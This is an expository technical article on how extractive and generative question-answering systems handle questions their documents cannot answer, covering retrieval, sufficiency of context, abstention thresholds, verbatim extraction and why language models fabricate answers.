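# Unanswerable questions in generative and extractive question answering: fabrication, grounding and abstention

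## Questions the documents cannot answer, and two kinds of system that face them

Document-based question answering means answering questions from a fixed collection of text, such as a product manual, a wiki or a body of case law. A search component selects a few passages that resemble the question, and an answering component turns them into a reply. People often ask questions that the collection does not answer. The right response is then an abstention, a reply that the answer is not available, but many systems answer anyway.

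*DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) gives a clear example. Its benchmark draws on the wiki of the video game *Minecraft* as it stood on 31 March 2025, but some of its questions concern items added to the game later. In one question, a player on horseback is about to jump a fence gate and asks how many armor points copper horse armor would provide. The retrieved pages list leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor but do not mention a copper version, because the wiki had no page on it until 29 July 2025. Minecraft's changelog for that day's test release lists copper horse armor with a value of 4.

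Three language models responded in three ways:

- Gemma 4 31B abstained. Its reply began "The provided context does not contain the answer" and added that it would need to know whether the item exists.
- Qwen3 32B, with step-by-step reasoning switched on, replied that copper horse armor is "not a recognized item in the game" and would therefore give 0 points. It then offered the value for golden horse armor, 7, in case the player had meant that. This is a premise denial: an assertion, without evidence, that the thing asked about does not exist.
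- Llama 3.3 70B gave the figure 8. This is a fabrication, a false or invented answer that no supplied passage supports.

The three models responded under different conditions. Gemma and Qwen received the retrieved pages, while Llama received no passages and answered from parametric knowledge, meaning what a model learned in training. When Llama received passages, it abstained.

The premise denial was false, but Thakur and colleagues would have counted it as a failure even if it had been true, because an item's absence from a wiki is no evidence that the item does not exist. A system does have evidence for correcting the user when its documents contradict the question. Peng, Choubey and colleagues (2024), in *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, give the example of a user who asks when the first Disney resort in Georgia opened. The question assumes that such a resort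 exists, which conflicts with the system's documents.

### From the question to the passages

Gemma and Qwen were part of a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) pipeline, which searches a document collection for passages and gives them to a language model to write the answer. The pipeline of Thakur and colleagues is typical and has four steps.

1. Before any question arrives, software cuts the documents into passages and indexes them. The 2,642 wiki pages became 11,612 passages of at most 1,500 characters, with some overlap between neighbours.
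2. When a question arrives, two searches run over the index. A keyword search ranks passages by the words they share with the question. An embedding search converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, and ranks passages by closeness. Each search returns its 20 best passages.
3. The software merges the two rankings. A passage at rank *r* in a list earns 1/(60 + *r*) from that list, the software adds up what it earned from both, and the five passages with the highest totals remain.
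4. The answering component receives the question with these five passages and produces the reply.

None of these steps tests whether a passage contains the answer. In the merging step, for example, a passage ranked first in both lists scores 2/61, or about 0.033, whether it states the answer or is merely the closest match among 11,612 passages. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, compare this with a web cache, which reports a miss when it does not hold the requested page. Semantic search has no such signal and returns its top passages even when the answer is not in the index.

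Search can also fail when the collection holds the answer. For questions that the wiki did answer, the five retrieved passages included the one the question came from in 91.0% of cases. In the other 9.0%, the answering component did not receive that passage. Whether it can answer from the documents therefore depends on the passages it receives, not just on what the collection contains.

### Two answering components

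An extractive system outputs only text that appears word for word in the supplied passages, usually a single span (a continuous stretch of text such as a name, a date or a sentence). It selects the span by scoring candidates, and it can return an empty output. Such a system could not have produced Llama's "8" unless an 8 appeared in the passages, but it could have returned the "7" that belongs to golden horse armor. The question "When was the director of the film *Parasite* born?", an example from Chen and colleagues, illustrates the same weakness. Suppose that one passage names Bong Joon-ho as the director and another mentions that the film won an award in 2019. The span "2019" is copied accurately and is a year, but it does not answer the question.

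A generative system is a language model that produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it may use words and facts that occur in no passage. If one passage names Bong as the director of *Parasite* and another gives 1969 as his year of birth, a generative system can join the two facts in a sentence that neither passage contains but that both together support. An extractive system that weighs each passage separately has little basis for ranking the second one higher, because it does not mention the film. But a generative system can also fill a gap with parametric knowledge or an invention, and the resulting sentence may read as well as a supported one.

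Either component can use the results of the same search. RAG usually refers to the generative arrangement, and Peng and colleagues also use the term this way.

### When the passages are enough

Judging that a system should have abstained requires a test of whether its passages were enough to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a question *Q* and a context *C*, the set of facts in the supplied passages, have sufficient context if and only if there is some answer *A′* that is a plausible answer to *Q* given the information in *C*. "Plausible" here means that *A′* could be an answer to this question. For example, a question about a birthplace calls for a location.

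Besides a plausible answer, Joren and colleagues also require that the context contain everything necessary for a definitive one, and they treat incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory information as insufficient. This excludes guesses, even reasonable ones. For example, leather horse armor gives 3 points and iron gives 5, according to Sportskeeda's players' guide *How to get copper horse armor in Minecraft*. A reader who knows only the older kinds could reasonably guess 4 for copper, but that information is not enough for a definitive answer. Thakur and colleagues likewise expect the model to abstain when only an analogy with older items could yield the answer.

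Some questions require several steps of reasoning. The reader may combine facts from the passages but may not supply a missing fact. For example, if the passages establish only that Bob's mother was born in New York, the reader cannot infer where Bob was born. If the passages also identify his mother as Alice and show that all of Alice's children were born in New York, the context is sufficient.

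To be sufficient for an ambiguous question, a context must resolve the ambiguity and answer the resolved question. Joren and colleagues give the example of asking what sport Mia plays, when the passages describe a Mia from New York who plays basketball and another from California who plays volleyball. They count this context as sufficient because it answers the question for either Mia. Ambiguity in the passages is harder to handle. "Ali lives in Paris" does not settle which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille settles it, but only for a reader who knows that no train runs from Texas to France. The definition therefore allows some common knowledge but does not specify exactly how much.

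Applying the definition does not require knowing the correct answer. Entailment, a related test, checks whether the passages support a given answer, while sufficiency requires only that they support some answer of the right kind. This matters in practice because a working system has no answer key when a user's question comes in, so it could not use a check that required one. Answer keys also contain errors and ambiguities. If two people share a name, the key may describe one and the passages the other, in which case the passages answer the question but do not entail the key.

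Joren and colleagues measured the difference on 115 question-and-context pairs that people had labelled without seeing the reference answers. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, matched the human labels in 93.0% of cases. An entailment model matched the labels in 82.6% of cases, even with the reference answers, and missed more than a quarter of the contexts that people considered sufficient. The sample is small but deliberately difficult, often because a passage names the right person or place without answering the question.

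Under this definition, passages can be sufficient even when they are wrong, because a document that clearly states a falsehood still contains a definitive answer.

### Near-miss and out-of-scope questions

Here, a question is unanswerable if the system's documents do not give enough context to answer it, even if the answer is known elsewhere. Some unanswerable questions are much harder to recognise than others.

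The copper horse armor question is a near-miss question because the passages discuss its topic but lack the fact needed to answer it. A question about tenancy law would be an out-of-scope question for the same wiki because the wiki does not cover that topic. The distinction depends on the collection as much as on the question, so the copper horse armor question would be out of scope for a library of tenancy law.

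Chen and colleagues show how much the distinction matters for simple safeguards. Using SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset that pairs passages with answerable and unanswerable questions, they counted how many of a question's words appear in the passage. They then measured how often this count ranked an answerable question above an unanswerable one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The count scored 0.993 when the unanswerable questions were unrelated to the passage, but 0.573 when annotators had written them about the passage itself. A designer who discards passages with too little word overlap may therefore stop nearly all out-of-scope questions but very few near-misses. In the copper case, "horse", "armor" and "points" all fit the retrieved pages, and only one adjective does not.

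Peng and colleagues define "out-of-database" requests as those that are highly relevant to the database but have no answer in it. These are near-misses, though the name can suggest out-of-scope questions. They also observe that a system is likely to turn away off-topic requests because nothing in its database is relevant. A test made up of off-topic requests would therefore provide little evidence of whether a system can recognise a missing fact.

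### Grounded and true

An answer is grounded if the supplied passages support it, and true if it matches the world. It can have either property without the other, and horse armor provides an example of each combination.

Sportskeeda's guide gives copper horse armor 4 points and counts five kinds of horse armor in Minecraft. The count is now out of date because a later test release added a netherite version. A system that reads only the guide will therefore give the right points for copper horse armor but the wrong number of kinds, even though the guide fully supports both answers.

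| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Grounded** | "Copper horse armor gives 4 points", from a system that has the guide | "There are five kinds of horse armor", from a system that has the guide |
| **Not grounded** | "Copper horse armor gives 4 points", as a guess from pages that list only the older kinds | "Copper horse armor gives 8 points", Llama's reply without passages |

Models sometimes guess correctly. Thakur and colleagues gave models their unanswerable questions without any passages, and GPT-OSS 120B, whose training data end before any of the relevant pages existed, still scored 19.8% accuracy. They attribute this to correct guesses from older game rules. A grader who checks only whether an answer is true would give credit for those guesses.

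Large public systems show the same separation. Oumi, a company that sells tools for building claim-checking models, analysed Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers at the top of search results. About 91% of the overviews based on Gemini 3 contained the correct answer, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported by the sources they cited. When Google replaced Gemini 2 with Gemini 3, accuracy rose, but so did the share of correct answers without full support, from 37% to 56%, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*.

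It is less certain how often the cited sources support the claims. Oumi found that they failed to support about a third of claims, whereas *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) reports that 11.0% of 98,020 claims were unsupported. Part of the gap may come from how much text each analysis counted as the source. Oumi checked claims against the cited fragments of web pages, and it acknowledges that Google's model may have used other text on those pages.

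Researchers also define groundedness differently. *Groundedness in Retrieval-augmented Long-form Generation* (2024) uses the fraction of sentences that a document supports. *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), a test on Canadian case law, uses the fraction of individual claims that the evidence supports, and scores accuracy separately. In *SpectraQuery* (2026), a language model grades the whole answer as 1, 0.5 or 0. An answer with three supported sentences and one unsupported one could score 0.75 by the fraction of supported sentences and 0.5 from the grader, and it would fail Oumi's requirement of full support.

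*Human-Calibrated Automated Testing and Validation of Generative Language Models* (2024) includes a measure that finds the most similar passage sentence for each sentence of the answer, then averages these similarities. This is risky for near-miss questions. The answer "Copper horse armor gives 7 points" closely resembles the passage sentence "Golden horse armor gives 7 points", so it may score well even though the passage does not support it.

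"Grounded accuracy", a natural name for the combination of the two properties, has no standard definition either. Here it means the share of given answers that are both correct and supported by the supplied passages:

grounded accuracy = (answers that are correct and supported) / (all answers given)

Grounded accuracy excludes abstentions, so it should be reported with coverage, the share of all questions that a system answers. Suppose a system answers 60 of 100 questions, and 45 of its answers are correct, of which 30 are also supported. Its grounded accuracy is 50%, because 30 of the 60 answers are both correct and supported, and its coverage is 60%. A system that answered only one of the 100 questions, correctly and with support, would have a grounded accuracy of 100% but a coverage of 1%.

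## How an extractive system chooses a span or returns nothing

An extractive system scores candidate spans, and one span always gets the highest score, whether or not the passage answers the question. To return nothing, the system therefore has to compare that score with something else, and the main designs differ in what they compare it with.

### Scoring every possible span

The most common extractive design comes from Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*. Tran and Kretchmar (2024), in *Towards Robust Extractive Question Answering Models*, described its training method as still standard in most extractive models. BERT is an encoder, a language model that takes in a whole text at once and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects the words on both sides of the token. The system answers a question in four steps.

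1. The software joins the question and the passage into one sequence, with a special marker token at the front and a separator between the two.
2. The encoder produces a vector *T*ᵢ for each token *i*. Because the question and the passage share one sequence, the vector for a number in the passage also reflects what the question asks.
3. Two further vectors, *S* for starts and *E* for ends, turn each token's vector into two scores. The start score is the dot product *S*·*T*ᵢ (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products), and the end score is *E*·*T*ᵢ.
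4. The score of a span from token *i* to token *j* is *S*·*T*ᵢ + *E*·*T*ⱼ. The system takes the pair with the highest sum, provided that the end does not come before the start.

*S* and *E* are the only new parts that Devlin and colleagues add to the encoder for this task. Training adjusts them, along with the encoder itself, on questions with known answers. A function called softmax turns the start scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

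P(answer starts at *i*) = exp(*S*·*T*ᵢ) / Σₖ exp(*S*·*T*ₖ)

It does the same for the end scores, and training raises the probabilities of the correct start and end.

This formula depends only on the differences between token scores. If a passage had just two tokens, with start scores of 2 and 0, the first would get a probability of 88%. It would get the same probability with scores of −8 and −10. A model trained this way learns which token in a passage is the most likely start, but not whether any token is a good one.

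### Questions written to have no answer

Early models could assume that the paragraph contained an answer, because their test questions all came with one. For *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid online workers to read Wikipedia paragraphs, write questions about them and highlight the answers. This produced 107,785 question-answer pairs from 536 articles. For 2.6% of the questions in the development and test sets, however, at least one additional worker found no answer in the paragraph.

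Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, argued that such a model only has to select the span that seems most related to the question, without checking that the text supports it as the answer. Their new version of the dataset, SQuAD 2.0, adds 53,775 unanswerable questions. Workers saw each paragraph with its existing questions and wrote up to five new ones that were unanswerable from the paragraph. Each new question had to refer to things in the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer of the right type. For example, one paragraph mentions an unnamed 1937 treaty on whaling and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A worker asked for the treaty's name and marked "Bald Eagle Protection Act" as the plausible wrong answer.

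These questions were deliberately written to resemble answerable ones. Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected 100 of them and found that 21 swapped a name, number or date for another, 20 used an antonym and 9 added or removed a negation. Another 7 turned out to be answerable.

The usual measure, F1, is based on how many words the system's answer shares with the reference answer, averaged over all questions and reported here out of 100. On an unanswerable question, an empty output scores 100 and anything else scores 0. The best of three existing models scored 85.8 on the old test but only 66.3 on the new one, even after training on the new questions. People scored 89.5 on the new test. A system that always returned nothing would have scored 48.9, because nearly half of the test questions had no answer.

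The planted wrong answers worked as intended. When the best model answered an unanswerable question in the development set, its output exactly matched the planted answer 55% of the time, compared with 46% for people who made the same mistake.

Rajpurkar and colleagues also made unanswerable questions in an easier way, by pairing existing questions with a different paragraph from the same article. The best model scored 83.0 on these, compared with 67.6 on the SQuAD 2.0 development set, so a paragraph on the right general subject was evidently not enough to make a question difficult.

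### The null score and its threshold

SQuAD 2.0 also supplied training examples of questions without answers, and Devlin and colleagues found a simple way to use them. They treated each unanswerable question as if its answer were the marker token at the front of the sequence. The marker has a vector, *C*, and so receives a start score and an end score like any other token. Their sum is the null score, *S*·*C* + *E*·*C*. The system returns a span only if

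best span score > null score + τ

where τ is a threshold that the designer sets. Otherwise it returns nothing. The rule makes up for what softmax leaves out, because the best span now has to beat a competitor that stands for "no answer".

Suppose such a model receives the question about copper horse armor and a page that lists only the older kinds. The span "7", which belongs to golden horse armor, has a start score of 3.2 and an end score of 2.9, for a total of 6.1. The null score is 7.4. These scores are invented. With a threshold of 0, the system abstains because the span would have to score more than 7.4. Lowering the threshold to −2 reduces the score needed to 5.4, so the system returns "7", which is wrong even though it is copied verbatim from the page.

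A designer might still lower the threshold to avoid false refusals. Suppose another player asks about leather horse armor, which the page does cover, and the correct span "3" scores 8.0 against a null score of 8.9.

| Threshold | Copper, not on the page ("7" scores 6.1, null 7.4) | Leather, on the page ("3" scores 8.0, null 8.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Abstains correctly | False refusal |
| −1 | Abstains correctly | Returns "3", correct |
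| −2 | Returns "7", wrong | Returns "3", correct |

A threshold of −1 handles both questions correctly because the correct span scores 0.9 below its null score and the wrong one scores 1.3 below. If the wrong span had been closer to its null score than the correct span was, no threshold would have worked for both. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Reducing both requires a model whose scores better separate answerable from unanswerable questions.

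Devlin and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 on the development set. This method treats a wrong answer to an unanswerable question and a false refusal as equally bad, because both get an F1 of 0, although a wrong drug dose, for example, may do far more harm than a refusal. The best threshold also depends on the share of questions that have no answer, which is one half in the development set of SQuAD 2.0 but one third in its training set. Rajpurkar and colleagues, whose models also used a tuned threshold, suspected that this mismatch was why tuning did slightly better than taking each model's most probable output. A company whose users ask mostly answerable questions would need to tune the threshold again on its own questions.

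BERT reached 83.1 on the SQuAD 2.0 test, against 78.0 for the best earlier system. Later models did better than people on the dataset's unanswerable questions, according to *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension* (2023), but more natural unanswerable questions from other datasets remained difficult.

### What the null score learns

One likely reason is that workers who write unanswerable questions on demand fall into habits. *Answerability in Retrieval-Augmented Open-Domain Question Answering* (2024) cites a 2019 analysis by Yatskar, who found that the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 often mix up entities or rest on false premises, and are generally easy to detect. Chen and colleagues found that a count of shared words barely separated these questions from answerable ones, but a trained model can use cues that such a count misses. Half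 of the questions that Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected came from swapping an entity, using an antonym or changing a negation, and a model can learn to detect these edits.

Tran and Kretchmar tested how well the ability to abstain transfers to other datasets. They trained three encoders (BERT, RoBERTa and SpanBERT) on SQuAD 2.0 with the standard null score, then gave them unanswerable questions from other sources. An empty output scores 1 on such questions and any other output scores 0, so the F1 score is the percentage of questions on which a model abstained. The models averaged 76.1 on the unanswerable questions of SQuAD 2.0 but only 47.3 on "information-seeking" questions, which people wrote without a particular passage in mind and a search later paired with one. A document-based system also uses search to pair questions with passages, so the lower figure is the better guide to performance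 in practice.

Another dataset, ACE-whQA, separates passages that contain something of the right type, such as a person for a "who" question, from passages that do not. The models abstained on 40.2% of the unanswerable questions when the passage contained something of the right type, and on 60.8% when it did not.

An added sentence could also mislead the models into false refusals. In one test, a passage stated that the Colorado River lay to the east, and the question asked for the body of water to the east. Tran and Kretchmar added a sentence that named "Sea" as the water body "to the not east". The passage still answered the question, but models trained on SQuAD 2.0 tend to return nothing at any sign that a sentence contradicts the question. Across this type of attack and a similar one, the average F1 score fell by 40.7 points. The null score therefore seems to respond to signs of contradiction,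 which many SQuAD 2.0 questions contain, as well as to missing information.

Tran and Kretchmar blame the training method, which teaches the model that an unanswerable question has an answer at the front marker. Their alternative keeps softmax but adds a second training target for every token. The start score should be positive at the token where an answer starts and negative everywhere else, and the end score should follow the same rule for the token where an answer ends. On an unanswerable question, all scores should be negative. Zero therefore serves as a fixed threshold, and the system returns nothing if the best span scores below it. They also inserted a second, artificial answer for about 20% of the answerable training questions, so that the models would not learn to expect exactly one answer.

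| F1 score, average of three encoders | Null score | Rule based on zero |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0, unanswerable | 76.1 | 81.1 |
| Information-seeking, unanswerable | 47.3 | 65.7 |
| ACE-whQA, unanswerable, nothing of the right type | 60.8 | 78.3 |
| ACE-whQA, unanswerable, something of the right type | 40.2 | 54.4 |
| SQuAD 2.0, answerable | 83.3 | 78.4 |
| ACE-whQA, answerable | 66.5 | 66.3 |

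The drop in score under attack shrank to 13.2 points. Part of the improvement comes from abstaining more in general, which lowered the score on SQuAD 2.0's answerable questions by 4.9 points. But scores on unfamiliar unanswerable questions rose by much more, 14 to 18 points. In the hardest case, where the passage contained something of the right type, the improved models still returned a wrong span for nearly half of the questions.

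### Marking evidence token by token

In a newer design, a classifier gives each token a probability of being evidence for the answer. The system outputs every stretch of text whose tokens pass a threshold, so it can return several spans from one passage instead of a single best span. If no token passes, it returns nothing, without needing a null score or a separate decision to abstain.

VerbatimRAG, an open-source system from the company KR Labs, can use such a classifier. It searches a document collection, extracts spans from the retrieved passages and places them in a template with citations to their sources. According to KR Labs' documentation, *Verbatim RAG*, the extractor can be either a small trained model or a large language model prompted to quote the relevant text. Kovács, Schmitt and Recski (2025) first used the approach in *KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025* to answer clinicians' questions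 from patient records. Their extractor accepted or rejected whole sentences.

*ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) moved the decision from sentences to tokens and applied the system to more than 114,000 research papers on computational linguistics. Its extractor, an encoder with 150 million parameters, processes the query and a passage together and keeps every token whose probability of being evidence exceeds 0.2. The software then drops spans shorter than 10 characters and joins neighbouring spans at most 20 characters apart. A much larger language model, Qwen 3.6 35B, produced the training labels by marking any evidence in about 21,000 pairs of queries and passages, roughly half of which contained none.

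For the test, Recski and colleagues paired each of 20 machine-written queries with the five passages that the search ranked highest for it. They marked the evidence by hand and found none in 53 of the 100 passages. They then compared extractors by word-level precision, recall and F1. Precision is the share of extracted words that the annotators had marked, recall is the share of marked words that the system extracted, and F1 combines the two.

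| Extractor | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier (150 million parameters) | 65.4 | 45.4 | 53.6 |
| GLM-5, the best prompted language model | 44.5 | 53.8 | 48.7 |
| Mistral Small, default prompt | 40.4 | 56.0 | 46.9 |
| Mistral Small, prompt for whole paragraphs | 34.2 | 73.0 | 46.6 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B, as used to label the training data | 39.4 | 57.4 | 46.7 |

The small classifier beat the model that had labelled its training data. But its lead in F1 is less secure than it looks, because the threshold of 0.2 was the best of four values that Recski and colleagues compared on these same 100 pairs. At 0.5, the classifier's F1 would have been 49.3, barely above that of GLM-5. The test also used only 20 queries, and the annotators, who were among the paper's authors, could measure their agreement only to a limited extent.

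The lead in precision is firmer, at about 21 points over GLM-5 at a threshold of 0.2, and it grew as the threshold rose. A prompt can shift the balance between precision and recall much as a threshold does. Asking Mistral for whole paragraphs raised its recall by 17 points and lowered its precision by 6.

The difference also shows in how often each extractor returned nothing. The small classifier returned nothing for 60 of the 100 passages, and Mistral, with the prompt for whole paragraphs, did so for 35. Only 53 passages lacked evidence, so the classifier was wrong to return nothing for at least 7. Mistral returned text from 65 passages when only 47 contained evidence, so it should have returned nothing for at least 18 of them. The paper gives only the totals, so the true number of errors could be higher for both.

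One near-miss in the test came from a query for the number of downsampled training examples in hate speech detection. A retrieved passage described a hate speech classifier's data in detail, including the size of each class, but did not mention downsampling. The small classifier and Mistral with its default prompt returned nothing. Four other extractors returned text from the passage, including tables of dataset sizes. Recski and colleagues picked this case as an illustration, so it does not show how often the classifier gets near-misses right.

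Small classifiers are not always more cautious than prompted language models. In the earlier work on patient records, the small trained classifier was the one that extracted too much. It had a precision of 0.46 and a recall of 0.91 on the development set, compared with 0.56 and 0.73 for the prompted language model. The balance between precision and recall seems to depend more on the training data and the threshold than on the type of extractor.

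Results for single passages also understate the risk for a whole question, because a system abstains only if the extractor returns nothing for every retrieved passage. If an extractor wrongly returns text from 10% of irrelevant passages, and these errors are independent, the chance of at least one error across five irrelevant passages is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Real errors are probably not independent, since passages on one topic are often similar, but an extractor still has to be much more reliable on each passage than the designer wants the system to be on each question.

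### How far "hallucination-free" holds

*ACL-Verbatim* promises "hallucination-free question answering" in its subtitle, and the VerbatimRAG developers' article *Build Hallucination-Free RAG with Verbatim* (2025) promises "zero hallucinations". The article argues that a generative model can distort even a fact in its input, for example by turning "60k examples" into "around 58,000". An extractor only selects existing words, so a user can trace every figure to its source.

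A token classifier cannot invent text, because it only outputs positions in a passage. This guarantee is weaker when a prompted language model does the extracting, because the model writes out the quotation token by token. The software then has to compare the quotation with the passage and reject any mismatch.

But the same article describes extraction as a classification task, in which the model decides whether a span answers the question, and classifiers make mistakes. The small classifier's precision was 65%, so about a third of the words it extracted were not in the text that annotators had marked as evidence. Some of those words may be harmless, because a sentence next to the evidence can provide useful context and the annotators could be very selective. In one passage of 4,700 characters, they marked only a single sentence of 92 characters. In *Evaluating Extraction-Based RAG*, a diploma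 thesis on VerbatimRAG, Kunerth (2026) found that the system's extractors often return full sentences where a shorter span would do, which lowers precision without necessarily misleading anyone. But about 52% of the spans the small classifier returned lay mostly outside the marked text, so the surplus is more than a few extra words at the edges.

Whether such output counts as hallucination depends on the definition. Recski and colleagues write that the term commonly covers "factually inaccurate, irrelevant, or nonsensical output". By that definition, their system is not hallucination-free, because some of its output is irrelevant. The narrower claim that the extracted text always appears in the source would be accurate.

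The template can also make an answer misleading. In the version for patient records, a language model writes an introductory phrase for each question, and the software inserts the extracted sentences below it. Kovács and colleagues show an answer that begins "The emergency salvage repair was performed due to:" and then lists three sentences from the record. The first is about the patient's ruptured aneurysm, which was the reason for the repair, but the third is about the wound healing well. The answer therefore presents the wound's recovery as a cause of the operation, even though every extracted sentence is verbatim.

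Kovács and colleagues acknowledge that the templates can introduce subtle hallucinations. The developers' article lists fixed templates as an option, and a neutral heading such as "Based on our research documents" avoids the problem. By default, however, a language model writes the template for each question. Kovács and colleagues also had to keep answers under 75 words, so they had a language model rewrite the longer ones, which were then no longer verbatim.

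### Accurate quotations that mislead

Even without a template, a quotation can mislead by leaving something out. In *Extractive is not Faithful*, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) collected 1,600 summaries of news articles from 16 systems that only copy sentences or parts of sentences. Two annotators checked each summary against its article and found at least one of five problems in 30.3% of the summaries.

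| Problem | Share of summaries |
|---|---|
| A pronoun or similar phrase no longer has a clear referent | 15.4% |
| A connecting word such as "but" has lost the text it connects to | 10.7% |
| The selection misleads in some other way, such as a change of tone | 4.9% |
| A pronoun or similar phrase now refers to the wrong thing | 3.9% |
| Two pieces seem connected in a way that the article does not support | 1.1% |

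One article reported that an Indian army team would climb Mount Everest to collect rubbish, and separately mentioned that more than 200 climbers had died trying to reach the peak. A summary placed "More than 200 climbers have died" directly before "to clean up the trash". Both phrases were copied accurately, but joining them produced the false claim that the climbers died to clean up trash.

In that example the source contradicts the summary, which was rare. Only the last two problems in the table produce statements that the article does not support, and they affected at most 5% of the summaries. By comparison, an earlier study that Zhang and colleagues cite found unsupported content in about 30% of generated summaries of articles from the same collection. With the more common problems in the table, each extract was true to the article, but someone who read only the extract could misunderstand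 it.

These systems are old and produced summaries, so the percentages do not carry over to question answering, but the causes of the problems do. An answer that reads "It gives 7 points" is useless or misleading if it leaves out the sentence that says what "it" refers to. The amount of cutting also matters. Among the 16 systems, the one that copied the first three sentences of each article had the fewest problems, and one that joined parts of sentences had the most. A model that returns one continuous span has little risk of creating a false connection, though the span can still lose its context. A token classifier that returns several fragments from different places runs both risks.

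Automatic checks catch few of these errors. Zhang and colleagues compared five existing measures with the annotators' judgements, and the best reached a correlation of only 0.37, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Several of these measures check whether the source supports each sentence of a summary, and a copied sentence passes by definition. Their own measure, designed to detect missing referents, connecting words with nothing to connect to, and changes of tone, reached 0.54. The citations in VerbatimRAG let users look up the text around a quotation, but users are likely to do so only if they suspect a problem.

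## Why a generative model answers without support

A generative system has no null score, so it must abstain by generating text such as "The passages do not say", which competes for probability with fluent answers. Researchers have examined several possible reasons why models often produce the fluent answer instead: how developers train and grade models, parametric knowledge, the influence of familiar names and related passages, and a weak link between what a model encodes about a question and what it writes.

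### Abstention as one sentence among many

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, based on the question, the passages and the reply so far. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Greedy decoding, the simplest way to produce a reply, takes the most probable token at each step.

Suppose a model receives the copper horse armor question with pages that cover only the older kinds of horse armor. The model opens with "Copper horse armor gives" with probability 0.6 and with "The passages do not say" with probability 0.4 (these probabilities are invented). After the first opening, the next token is "7", "4" or "5".

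| Complete reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| "The passages do not say" | 0.40 |
| "Copper horse armor gives 7" | 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.24 |
| "Copper horse armor gives 4" | 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.21 |
| "Copper horse armor gives 5" | 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 |

The abstention is the most probable complete reply, but greedy decoding returns "7" because it chooses the opening words first. After "Copper horse armor gives", a number is almost certain to come next. Sampling tokens according to their probabilities would produce an abstention 40% of the time.

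The designer of an extractive system could correct this balance by adjusting the threshold τ, but a generative system has no built-in threshold. An instruction in the prompt or further training can make abstentions more probable, but either also shifts the probabilities of many other sentences.

### Why pretraining produces errors

The best-known account of where these probabilities come from is *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). It starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text, and shows that this stage leads to errors even if the text contains none.

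Their proof connects writing to a simpler task, which is to decide whether a given text is valid. Take a finite set of plausible texts and divide it into valid texts *V* and errors *E*. Half of the examples in the simpler task are valid texts, drawn as they occur in the training data, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can do this task: the software labels a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

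generation error ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

Generation error is the probability that the model's own output is an error. The factor of 2 comes from the two ways in which the classifier can go wrong:

- **It accepts an error.** The model must have given this error a probability above 1/|*E*|, but the error makes up only 1/(2|*E*|) of the examples. It therefore adds at least twice as much to the generation error as to the misclassification rate.
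- **It rejects valid texts.** If the rejected texts make up 10% of the examples, they make up 20% of the training data, because only half of the examples are valid. A model that matches the training data in this respect also puts about 20% of its output on texts below the threshold. Valid texts can account for very little of that output, since there are only |*V*| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|. The rest must be errors.

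The term δ is the difference between the share of training text above the threshold and the share of the model's output above it. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large δ could fit the training data better just by rescaling its probabilities. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would have a large δ.

A question about someone's birthday has 364 possible wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and an abstention, so |*V*|/|*E*| in the bound is 2/364, or about 0.005. If the classifier misjudged 20% of birthday statements, a model with a δ of zero would give a wrong birthday at least 39% of the time.

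Kalai and colleagues also estimate that a model's error rate on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, should be at least about as high as the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training data, because many facts seen once suggest that many others were never seen. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. The exact bound subtracts some corrections and would be about 18% with 100 million training examples and a δ of zero. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

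The value for copper horse armor is a fact of this kind, at least for a model whose training data predate it. But the birthday estimate assumes that the model answers from its training alone. The general bound also covers prompts with passages, if they resemble those in training. Calculating a number from that bound would require measuring how often a model misjudges whether an answer is valid given the passages, which Kalai and colleagues do not do.

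The bound applies only to models straight out of pretraining. A system that answered a fixed list of questions from a database, did sums with a calculator and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to reduce false statements, and the bound does not explain why fabrication survives that later stage.

### Why grading rewards a guess

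Kalai and colleagues blame the tests developers use to judge their models. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including an abstention. A model with a 25% chance of guessing the armor value would score 0.25 points on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining.

Guessing is always optimal under such a test. The test-taker does not know the correct answer but knows that some reply other than an abstention would earn the point. Because the number of plausible replies is finite, at least one of them has a probability above zero of being correct. That reply has an expected score above zero, while an abstention scores exactly zero. The result would change if the test deducted points for wrong answers.

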